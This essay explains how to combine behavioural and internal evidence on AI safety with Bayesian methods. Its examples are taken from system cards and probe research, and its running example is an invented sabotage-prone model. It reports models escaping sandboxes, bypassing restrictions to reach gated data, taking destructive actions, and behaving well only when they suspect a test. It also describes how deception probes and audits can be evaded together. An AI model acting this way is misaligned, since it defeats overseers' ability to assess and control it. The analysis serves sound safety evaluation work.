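# Combining internal and behavioural evidence about AI safety: probabilistic and structured methods

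## The findings to be combined and the probability needed to combine them

Evidence about whether an AI model is safe comes in several forms. Behavioural evidence is what the model does in evaluations, in conversations staged by auditors, under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and in monitored use. Internal evidence comes from the network's weights (the parameters fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). Developers also know how they trained the model, and they can read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anyone deciding whether to release the model must combine all of this into a single judgement. Two tests that find no sign of a problem may give separate reasons for confidence, or they may both reflect the same reason.

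Statisticians, safety engineers and regulators have developed formal methods for combining evidence, including likelihood ratios, latent class models, Bayesian networks, confidence assessment in assurance cases, Dempster–Shafer belief functions and weight-of-evidence reviews. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines its findings by argument and judgement, and its recent assessments are good examples of this.

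### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic says it publishes a system card, a long account of test results, with each model release, and publishes a risk report every three to six months (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different sets of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

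Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research (the study of a model's internals). One behavioural test ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Whether the model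 thought it was being tested matters more when the test result is good.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model nevertheless stayed at "low". The audit may count for little beside the incidents, or the scale may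 be too coarse to register the improvement, but a reader can't tell which from the rating alone.

For its rating, the Opus 5.5 card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which sets out its reasoning as numbered claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment here means aims or dispositions that conflict with what the developer intended, and the claim concerns misalignment that is severe, widespread and undetected. Four lines of evidence support it. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier Anthropic models each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely, as does an examination of the training that the models in question actually went through.

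So four moderate conclusions become one strong conclusion. This can be sound if each line of evidence adds something the others do not contain. For example, if the good experience with earlier models came largely from the same audits that Anthropic ran on the newer ones, a flaw in the audits would weaken two of the four lines at once, and "very unlikely" would be too strong.

Outside readers have noticed how much these ratings depend on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, calls the company's assessments of its risk categories "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers data, the numbers go up, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for misalignment. But he objects that nobody has stated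 what result on the biological tests would have led to a different decision, and this objection applies generally.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, recount that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals and left operators to argue how their plant met them. A safety case starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, divides it into narrower claims, and gives an argument for why the evidence bears on each one. This argument is easy to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an AI safety case that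 places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. They also object that AI developers rely on tests of the finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that under time pressure, and with AI systems drafting the documents, a safety case or system card may exist without anyone having understood the system. Supporters of safety cases, including Habli and colleagues, acknowledge that industries adopted them on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. In its basic form, an assurance case shows which findings support which claim but has no rule for working out how probable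 the findings together make the claim.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot reveal

The audit on which Opus 5.5 did so well consists of staged conversations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. It can also write the opening of the target's replies and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. The audit produces scores, while other behavioural tests produce rates, such as the 3.1% above. The audit gives no evidence about situations the auditors did not think to stage. It also shows only how the target behaves when it may recognise that it is being audited, and the scores omit any bad behaviour that the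 judge model fails to recognise.

Monitored use includes situations that no auditor devised. In its October account of unintended actions, Anthropic described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These qualitative findings show that a behaviour occurs, but they are hard to turn into a rate. That requires counting the occasions on which the model could have done the same and did not, and estimating how many cases the monitors missed. Monitoring also cannot reveal a behaviour that would occur only in situations that have not yet arisen.

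A reasoning monitor is a person or, more often, another model that reads the target model's written reasoning and flags suspicious passages. It can catch a plan before the target acts on it, but it cannot see anything the target does not write down. For example, in its June 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being evaluated was significant and "not always verbalized".

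That assessment also shows what internal evidence can add. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. This behaviour alone would have been equally consistent with clumsiness. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware its actions were transgressive as it took them, which makes clumsiness a less plausible explanation.

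The most common internal tool discussed below is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect texts whose correct labels they know, such as honest and deceptive replies, record the activations each text produces, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula then gives a new transcript a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. A probe may fail if the model represents deception differently in the new setting than in the training examples. It may also respond to something that merely accompanied deception in those examples, such as topic or tone.

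Facts about training are a different kind of evidence because they don't come from observing the finished model's behaviour or internals. A developer can examine which behaviours training rewarded and judge how likely that process is to produce a schemer. The result is an argument, usually with a likelihood stated in words, and its reliability is limited by current understanding of how training shapes a model.

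### Bayes' rule in odds form

To pool findings of such different sorts, one needs a common unit, and probability theory provides one. Call the claim in question $H$ and a finding $E$. The odds of $H$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after the finding:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

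The bar means "given" and $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds of $H$ before the finding. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. For example, if the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the finding is half as probable under $H$ as under $\neg H$, the odds drop to 1 to 8, and the probability of $H$ drops from 20% to about 11%.

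For a test that returns either "flag" or "clean", two error rates fix the likelihood ratios. The miss rate is the probability of a clean result when the problem is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability of a flag when the problem is absent. A clean result therefore has the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{\text{miss rate}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

and a flag has (1 − miss rate) divided by the false-alarm rate. Both rates matter. A test that comes back clean 30% of the time whether or not the problem exists has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and its result should change nobody's mind.

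This scheme can account for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If a model with bad dispositions behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the miss rate of behavioural tests rises and the likelihood ratio of a clean result moves towards 1, making the result weaker evidence. Qualitative findings are harder to include. To use the discovery that Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions, someone would have to estimate how probable that discovery was if $H$ were true and if $H$ were false, and no table of error rates gives those probabilities.

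With two findings the rule needs one more piece of information:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg H)}$$

The last fraction depends on how probable the second finding is once the first is known. It reduces to the ordinary likelihood ratio of the second finding if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether $H$ is true, learning one finding does not change the probability of the other. We can then multiply the two likelihood ratios.

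Two decent tests for the same infection agree most of the time, even if they are conditionally independent, because both respond to the infection. They are conditionally independent if, among infected people, a miss by one test does not change the probability that the other misses too, and if the same holds for false alarms among healthy people.

### The running example

A small invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers, none of which were measured on a real model.

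Let $H$ be the claim that a certain model has a hidden disposition to sabotage work: in some circumstances it would deliberately spoil a task and conceal the fact. Before any test, the evaluators put the probability of $H$ at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then run a behavioural audit and a probe with these properties:

| | Clean if $H$ is true (miss rate) | Flag if $H$ is true | Clean if $H$ is false | Flag if $H$ is false (false-alarm rate) |
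|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | 30% | 70% | 95% | 5% |
| Probe | 20% | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Both come back clean.

In practice, the prior would come from facts about training and from experience with earlier models, much like three of the four lines of evidence in Anthropic's Claim 3. Evaluators who have already used those facts to arrive at 10% can't count them again as new findings. The table describes the audit and the probe separately, so it doesn't show how often the two miss the same models.

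### One model, many transcripts

The claim $H$ is about a single model, whereas an error rate is a frequency over a population. For example, Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, but that does not make it 3.1% probable that the model has a disposition to sabotage. A model with such a disposition might never reach outside the sandbox because it was careful, and a harmless but overeager one might well do so more often.

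The same gap affects the probe. Researchers typically validate a probe on transcripts, so a 20% miss rate would mean that the probe failed to flag one deceptive transcript in five. The running example instead requires the share of models with the disposition for which the whole procedure ends in a clean verdict. These two rates can differ greatly. Suppose an evaluator applies the probe to ten deceptive transcripts from one model and counts any flag as a flag on the model. If misses fall at random across transcripts, the chance that all ten go unflagged is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If the probe instead works perfectly on four models out of five and fails completely on the fifth, which represents deception differently, that chance is 20%. A validation study that pooled transcripts evenly from many models would report a 20% miss rate in both cases.

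Checking more transcripts makes a false alarm more likely. If each honest transcript has a 10% chance of being flagged and errors are independent, ten honest transcripts from an innocent model will produce at least one flag about 65% of the time. The evaluator would therefore need more than one flag before judging the model bad.

The rates in the running example are defined as rates over models. To measure such rates, researchers would need many models known to have the disposition and many known to lack it. They can train models with a planted disposition and count how many of them each test catches. But a planted disposition may be easier or harder to find than one that arose unnoticed in ordinary training, so the measured rate applies to the latter only if the two are similar in the respects that affect the test.

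## How much one finding should change belief

A likelihood ratio of 4 and a likelihood ratio of 1/4 cancel exactly, although 4 looks like much the larger number. Logarithms remove this lopsidedness. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. For a claim $C$ and a finding $E$, it is

$$W(C:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

The weight is positive if the finding supports the claim, negative if it counts against it, and zero if the finding is equally probable either way. Bayes' rule becomes an addition: the log odds before the finding, plus its weight, equal the log odds afterwards. (Regulators use the same phrase for a structured review of all the evidence on a question, which is something else.)

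### Turing's decibans

Good got the idea from Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Turing had worked the method out for himself. Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that when he told Turing it was essentially Bayes' theorem, Turing replied "I suppose so". In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that Turing named the unit of weight the "ban" when the logarithm has base 10, after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can sense directly. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that logarithms were practical because clerks could add scores much more easily than they could multiply ratios.

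Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, illustrates the addition with a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five does, in Turing's admittedly made-up statistics, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. Three facts about the man are available:

| Finding | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Ratio | Decibans |
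|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The weights sum to 18.1 decibans. Subtracting 6 leaves 12.1, which is odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

Turing noted that this sum requires conditional independence, which could easily fail here. If invalids of all kinds tend to sleep downstairs and to die in bed, these two facts are correlated even among men with healthy hearts. Their joint probability in that group is then higher than 1/4 × 1/20, and the sum overstates the evidence for heart failure. Good adds that simple addition usually requires both the claim and its negation to be specific enough to fix the probability of every outcome. The claim "This model has a hidden disposition to sabotage work" is not that specific, because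 it covers both careful and careless saboteurs, and a careful one is more likely to pass every test.

### The running example with independent tests

This calculation assumes for now that the audit and the probe are conditionally independent. The clean audit has a ratio of 0.95/0.30 = 3.17 in favour of safety, which here means only that the model lacks the disposition. The clean probe has a ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. The product of the two ratios is 14.25, or 11.5 decibans. The odds of $H$ fall from 1:9 to about 1:128, and its probability falls from 10% to 0.77%.

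The other possible outcomes would have led to very different conclusions:

| Audit | Probe | Probability of $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.77% |
| Clean | Flag | 22% |
| Flag | Clean | 26% |
| Flag | Flag | 93% |

A flag from the probe counts 0.80/0.10 = 8 to 1 for $H$, while a clean result counts only 4.5 to 1 against it, so a flag would more than undo a clean audit. The two differ in strength because a different error rate limits each one. A clean result can count for at most 1 divided by the miss rate, which is 5 to 1 for this probe even if it never raised a false alarm. The limit for a flag is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, or 10 to 1 for this probe.

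Setting a probe to raise fewer false alarms makes its clean results weaker evidence. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a probe for falsification by AI agents. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the trajectories (records of an agent's whole run) in which the agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If both rates applied to whole trajectories, a clean result would favour no falsification by about 2.3 to 1 at the 2% setting and 1.2 to 1 at the 1% setting. The true ratios are probably lower, because a harmless trajectory contains many turns and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

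Good recounts that Turing also calculated in advance how much weight of evidence a procedure would yield on average. In the running example, if the model lacks the disposition, the probe is the better test, yielding an average of 5.0 decibans in favour of safety compared with 4.2 for the audit. If the model has the disposition, the audit is better, yielding an average of 6.5 decibans in favour of $H$ compared with 5.9 for the probe.

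### Measuring support separately from belief

After two clean results, the evaluators are 99.2% confident that the model is safe, but they were already 90% confident before testing. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn that a claim in an assurance case may be highly probable given the evidence only because it was highly probable already. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging such cases. To judge what a finding contributes, they use confirmation measures, such as weight of evidence, which are formulas from philosophy for how strongly evidence supports a claim.

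Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives a result that depends on the initial probability as well as on the finding. The clean audit raises the probability of safety from 90% to 96.6%, a gain of 6.6 points. If the evaluators had started at 50%, the same audit would have raised it to 76%, a gain of 26 points. Good objects that, under this measure, a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 equals a rise from 3/4 to certainty, which seems plainly wrong. He argues that the weight of a finding should depend only on how probable the finding is if the claim is true and if it is false, and that the final probability should depend only on this weight and the initial probability. If weights must also add, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only possible measure, apart from the choice of unit.

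Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed another measure in 1952:

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)-P(E\mid\neg C)}{P(E\mid C)+P(E\mid\neg C)}$$

This measure runs from −1 to 1 and ranks findings in the same order as Good's measure, since both depend on the likelihood ratio. The clean audit scores 0.52 and the clean probe 0.64. Together they score 0.87 rather than the sum of their scores, 1.16, which would exceed the maximum.

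The choice between these formulas matters less than the thinking needed to estimate their inputs. To use Good's measure, an assessor has to estimate how probable the finding would be if the claim were false, which means considering the opposing view. Bloomfield and Rushby use the measure to test whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. They recommend using such measures qualitatively, with numerical experiments to train judgement, and advise against treating any one score as a rigid pass mark. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they use Good's measure to help decide whether a piece of evidence is acceptable, and then take the probability of the claim given that evidence as their confidence in the claim.

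They also want assessors to measure support for the claim that matters, which may not be the claim that the data most directly support. Their example is the US Army Air Force's count of bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat during the Second World War. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine 1.11. This was good evidence about where returning aircraft had taken damage, but poor evidence that the fuselage needed armour, because aircraft with badly damaged engines had not returned. Similarly, a probe's transcripts support claims about how the model behaved in the probe more directly than claims about its dispositions.

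### What a clean record can show

Each test in the running example gives one verdict per model. In many behavioural evaluations, evaluators instead run a large number of trials and report that none went wrong. Suppose that a bad model fails once in 10,000 trials and a good one never does. The bad model will get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 90% of the time. The clean record therefore has a ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of safety, which would lower the probability of the problem from 10% to 9.1%.

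Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July, works out the general case. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate $p_u$ with a lower, acceptable rate $rp_u$. The fraction $r$ is usually one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If $n$ independent trials produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

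$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n$$

This ratio has elevated risk in the numerator, so smaller values are stronger evidence of safety. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 trials, the inverse ratio, in favour of safety, is about 1.05. This is lower than the 1.1 above because the acceptable model now also fails occasionally.

To multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor $\tau$ or less, evaluators need roughly $-\ln\tau/(p_u(1-r))$ clean trials. With $r$ at one half, Kaur's exact figures are:

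| Effect of a clean record on the odds of elevated risk | $p_u$ = 1 in 100 | $p_u$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p_u$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by half | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is enough to cut the odds to a tenth if the elevated rate is 1 in 100. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean record cannot halve the odds once the rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

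The evidence needed to justify release depends on the prior and the stakes. Kaur's rule is to release a model if the odds of elevated risk are no higher than $1/L$, where $L$ is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If $L$ = 100 in the running example, the evaluators must move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 100, which requires a ratio of at least 11.1 in favour of safety. The two clean results have a combined ratio of 14.25, which is just enough, though neither result would be enough alone.

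Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and the clean record carries more at higher rates. This is true, but the clean record outweighs a failure that points the other way only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, as Kaur notes, a single failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, because the elevated rate would probably have produced more failures. At 1%, for example, Kaur gives the clean record 1.4 times the weight of a single failure, but both results point towards safety. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive, while a clean record provides almost no evidence.

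The formula assumes that trials are independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't, because prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A clean record is also evidence about deployment only if the test prompts resemble what users will send. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, however, and Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. The harm rates in the calculations are also assumptions, so I trust the contrast between common and rare harms more than any particular figure.

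Red-teamers who adapt to the model's answers can be far better at eliciting harm than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur handles this by replacing the two harm rates with $q_1$ and $q_0$, the probabilities that a procedure elicits harm from a model with elevated risk and from an acceptable one. In an invented example with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign counts 9 to 1 in favour of safety. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if $q_0$ is 0.85, the unsuccessful campaign counts only 1.5 to 1, so a high $q_1$ alone does not make a procedure informative. The audit in the running example fits this scheme, with $q_1$ = 0.70 and $q_0$ = 0.05.

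A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert chooses each prompt based on the last reply. To measure $q_1$, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Even a reported rate would overestimate $q_1$ for a model that recognises the evaluation and behaves better than the control did.

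For tasks with several steps, the value of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start an agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can have that confidence for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they can have it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the audit, which the audit can't check.

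### Internal findings and rival explanations

Kaur's calculations apply to counts of harmful outputs. Kaur writes that interpretability findings need their own model of how the evidence arises, and leaves that model for later work. Much of the difficulty is in estimating $P(E\mid\neg C)$, the probability of the finding if the claim is false.

A claim can usually be false in several ways. The codebreakers faced a similar problem when a message might be of several types, each with its own statistics. Zabell describes their solution, which was to average the likelihood ratios according to how often each type occurred. The same kind of averaging gives the denominator of a likelihood ratio. If $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ are the different ways in which $C$ could be false, then

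$$P(E\mid\neg C)=\sum_i P(A_i\mid\neg C)\,P(E\mid A_i)$$

Each $A_i$ that makes the finding probable is a rival explanation of it. To use the formula, evaluators have to know what the rivals are, how common they are and how often each produces the finding.

Suppose the probe in the running example had raised a flag, but its 10% false-alarm rate came from tests on models that answer questions plainly. Suppose also that a quarter of harmless models often write fiction or play characters, and that the probe flags 60% of these. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 22.5%, so a flag favours $H$ by 3.6 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. On its own, the flag would raise the probability of $H$ from 10% to 28%, compared with 47% under the original figures.

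Real probes do respond to harmless text of this kind. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested existing deception probes on honest material that looks deceptive on the surface. The probes often raised false alarms when models wrote sarcasm, gave wrong answers as part of a game, spoke as a medieval peasant, or translated a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on narrow sets of contrasting examples appear to rely on stylistic features that accompany deception, such as hedging and shorter replies. More varied training data helped. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the honest texts used to measure it.

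Sometimes the data cannot distinguish between two explanations. Researchers often train a probe by instructing a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others, then labelling each conversation by its instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model always obeys, the conversations with deceptive instructions are exactly the ones in which it lied. The probe may have learned to detect either the instruction or the lie. Both explanations predict the same scores on this data, so more conversations of the same kind won't help. Researchers need cases in which the model disobeys, such as by telling the truth despite an instruction to deceive.

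A clean result can also have more than one explanation. The probe's 20% miss rate might have been measured on models in which researchers planted the disposition. Suppose that in half of the models where the disposition arose naturally, the probe can barely read how the network represents deception, and 90% of the models in that half come back clean. The overall miss rate for naturally arising cases is then 55%, and a clean probe result favours safety by 1.6 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. Combined with the clean audit, this result leaves the probability of $H$ at 2.1%, nearly three times the earlier figure. Some statistical methods are meant to estimate such error rates from how often tests agree.

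The finding that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions also has a rival explanation. The internal signal may have reflected a prohibition in the text, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking it. Researchers could check by running the analysis on episodes in which the model read a similar prohibition and obeyed it. If the signal were just as strong there, it would be little evidence of awareness.

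No such check covers explanations nobody has thought of. In an example from Turing's own work, three messages all had the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places. He put the initial chance that a rule of the cipher placed them there at about 1 in 5 million, and the three messages raised this to odds of about 60 to 1 in favour. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance. The rule might have held for one day only, or VG might have stood for a common pair of letters such as TH. Either would make the finding more probable without the fixed rule, so 60 to 1 would be too high.

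## Why findings about the same model share errors

After two clean results, the probability of a hidden disposition in the running example was 0.77%. That figure assumes that a miss by the audit makes a miss by the probe no more likely, and one shared weakness is enough to break this assumption. Suppose that a quarter of the models with the disposition recognise tests and behave well in them. The audit misses 90% of these models. The probe misses half of them, because it reads transcripts in which the model does nothing wrong. Within each group, the two tests miss independently:

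| Models with the disposition | Share | Audit misses | Probe misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise tests | 25% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Do not recognise tests | 75% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

The overall miss rates are still 30% and 20%, but both tests now miss 12% of the bad models instead of 6%. The two clean results favour safety by 7.1 to 1 instead of 14.25 to 1, and the probability of $H$ is 1.5%, twice the earlier figure. The term in Bayes' rule that changed is $P(\text{probe clean}\mid\text{audit clean},H)$, which rose from 20% to 40%. If a bad model has passed the audit, it is probably one that recognises tests, and the probe is worse at catching those. (A Bayesian network can represent such a common cause as a variable of its own.)

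False alarms can coincide too. For example, both tests may flag a harmless model that tends to play villains. If 2% of harmless models set off both tests, instead of the 0.5% that independence implies, two flags raise the probability of $H$ to 76% rather than 93%.

### Three measures, and why agreement is not one of them

The most direct measure is the correlation of errors given the truth. For models with the disposition, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two miss rates and $m_{12}$ the rate at which both tests miss:

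$$\rho_H=\frac{m_{12}-m_1m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}$$

The correlation between misses is zero if they are independent and 0.33 in the table above. False alarms among harmless models have their own correlation, which may be quite different.

Conditional mutual information measures how much one result $T_1$ reveals about another result $T_2$ once the truth is known:

$$I(T_1;T_2\mid H)=\sum_{h}P(h)\sum_{t_1,t_2}P(t_1,t_2\mid h)\log_2\frac{P(t_1,t_2\mid h)}{P(t_1\mid h)\,P(t_2\mid h)}$$

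Here $h$ indicates whether the disposition is present or absent. In the table, the value among bad models is 0.07 bits. If the tests are independent on harmless models, which make up 90% of the population, the average across all models is 0.007 bits. Evaluators who care about missed problems should therefore report the value for each group separately.

Researchers who compare language models on multiple-choice questions often measure agreement when both are wrong, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option on the questions they both fail. This measure is useless for tests that return only "clean" or "flag", because two tests that are both wrong about a bad model must both have returned "clean", so they always agree.

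Raw agreement, the share of all cases on which two tests give the same result, depends mostly on how often each test is right and how rare the problem is. In the running example, it is 83.6% with independent errors and 84.8% with the shared misses in the table, even though the shared misses double the probability of $H$ after two clean results.

Real data show the same insensitivity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports the share of turns in the behavioural audit in which the model seemed aware of a test. Internal readings alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, the model's words alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Neither did in 83.0%, and the remaining 9.4% were ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous turns, the two methods agree 92% of the time, while independent methods with the same flag rates would agree 91.5% of the time. Of the turns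 flagged by at least one method, only about 4% were flagged by both. Nobody knows in which of these turns the model was aware, so the disagreements could be false alarms by one method or misses by the other.

### Labels and planted dispositions

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Every method it reviewed took its labels from something an observer could see: the model's reply when asked, its written reasoning, or the source and wording of the prompt. Labels for deception also depend on what observers can see. If graders label a transcript honest because they saw nothing wrong, the probe learns to treat well-hidden deception as honesty. It then tends to miss what the graders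 miss, which raises $P(\text{probe clean}\mid\text{audit clean},H)$. Labels that mistake harmless role-play for deception raise the corresponding probability of a joint false alarm.

Such labels can also hide shared errors during validation. If the grader and the probe both miss a deceptive transcript, the probe's "clean" result is counted as correct, so its measured miss rate is too low.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reduced this risk by training probes mainly on false statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so that the label can be determined from the text. They estimate that 0.74% of their 163,016 labels are wrong. They based this estimate on the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so it leaves out any errors that Fable 5 shared with the original labelling.

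Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign, can link two tests in a similar way. They are expensive to build, so the developers of an audit and the developers of a probe may well tune their tests on the same few models. Both tests then become good at finding dispositions like the planted ones, but may miss other kinds. If a bad model passes the audit, its disposition is more likely to be of an unfamiliar kind, which again makes the probe more likely to miss it.

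A property planted in a model organism can be very specific. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Across 3,176 prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model had written that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). Its appearance was almost uncorrelated with comments that somebody might be testing the model's intentions (−0.09). Any detectors tuned on this organism would share a bias towards exam-like cues.

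An organism may lack the property that its builders intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight organisms trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On one, meant to underperform in mathematics, the probes reached an AUC of 63%. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing.) The AUC rose to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, and the researchers argue that the model had not really believed it had the goal. If they are right, every test calibrated on this organism uses the same wrong label.

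### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the shared cause of error that developers discuss most. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. This would weaken the evidence from both.

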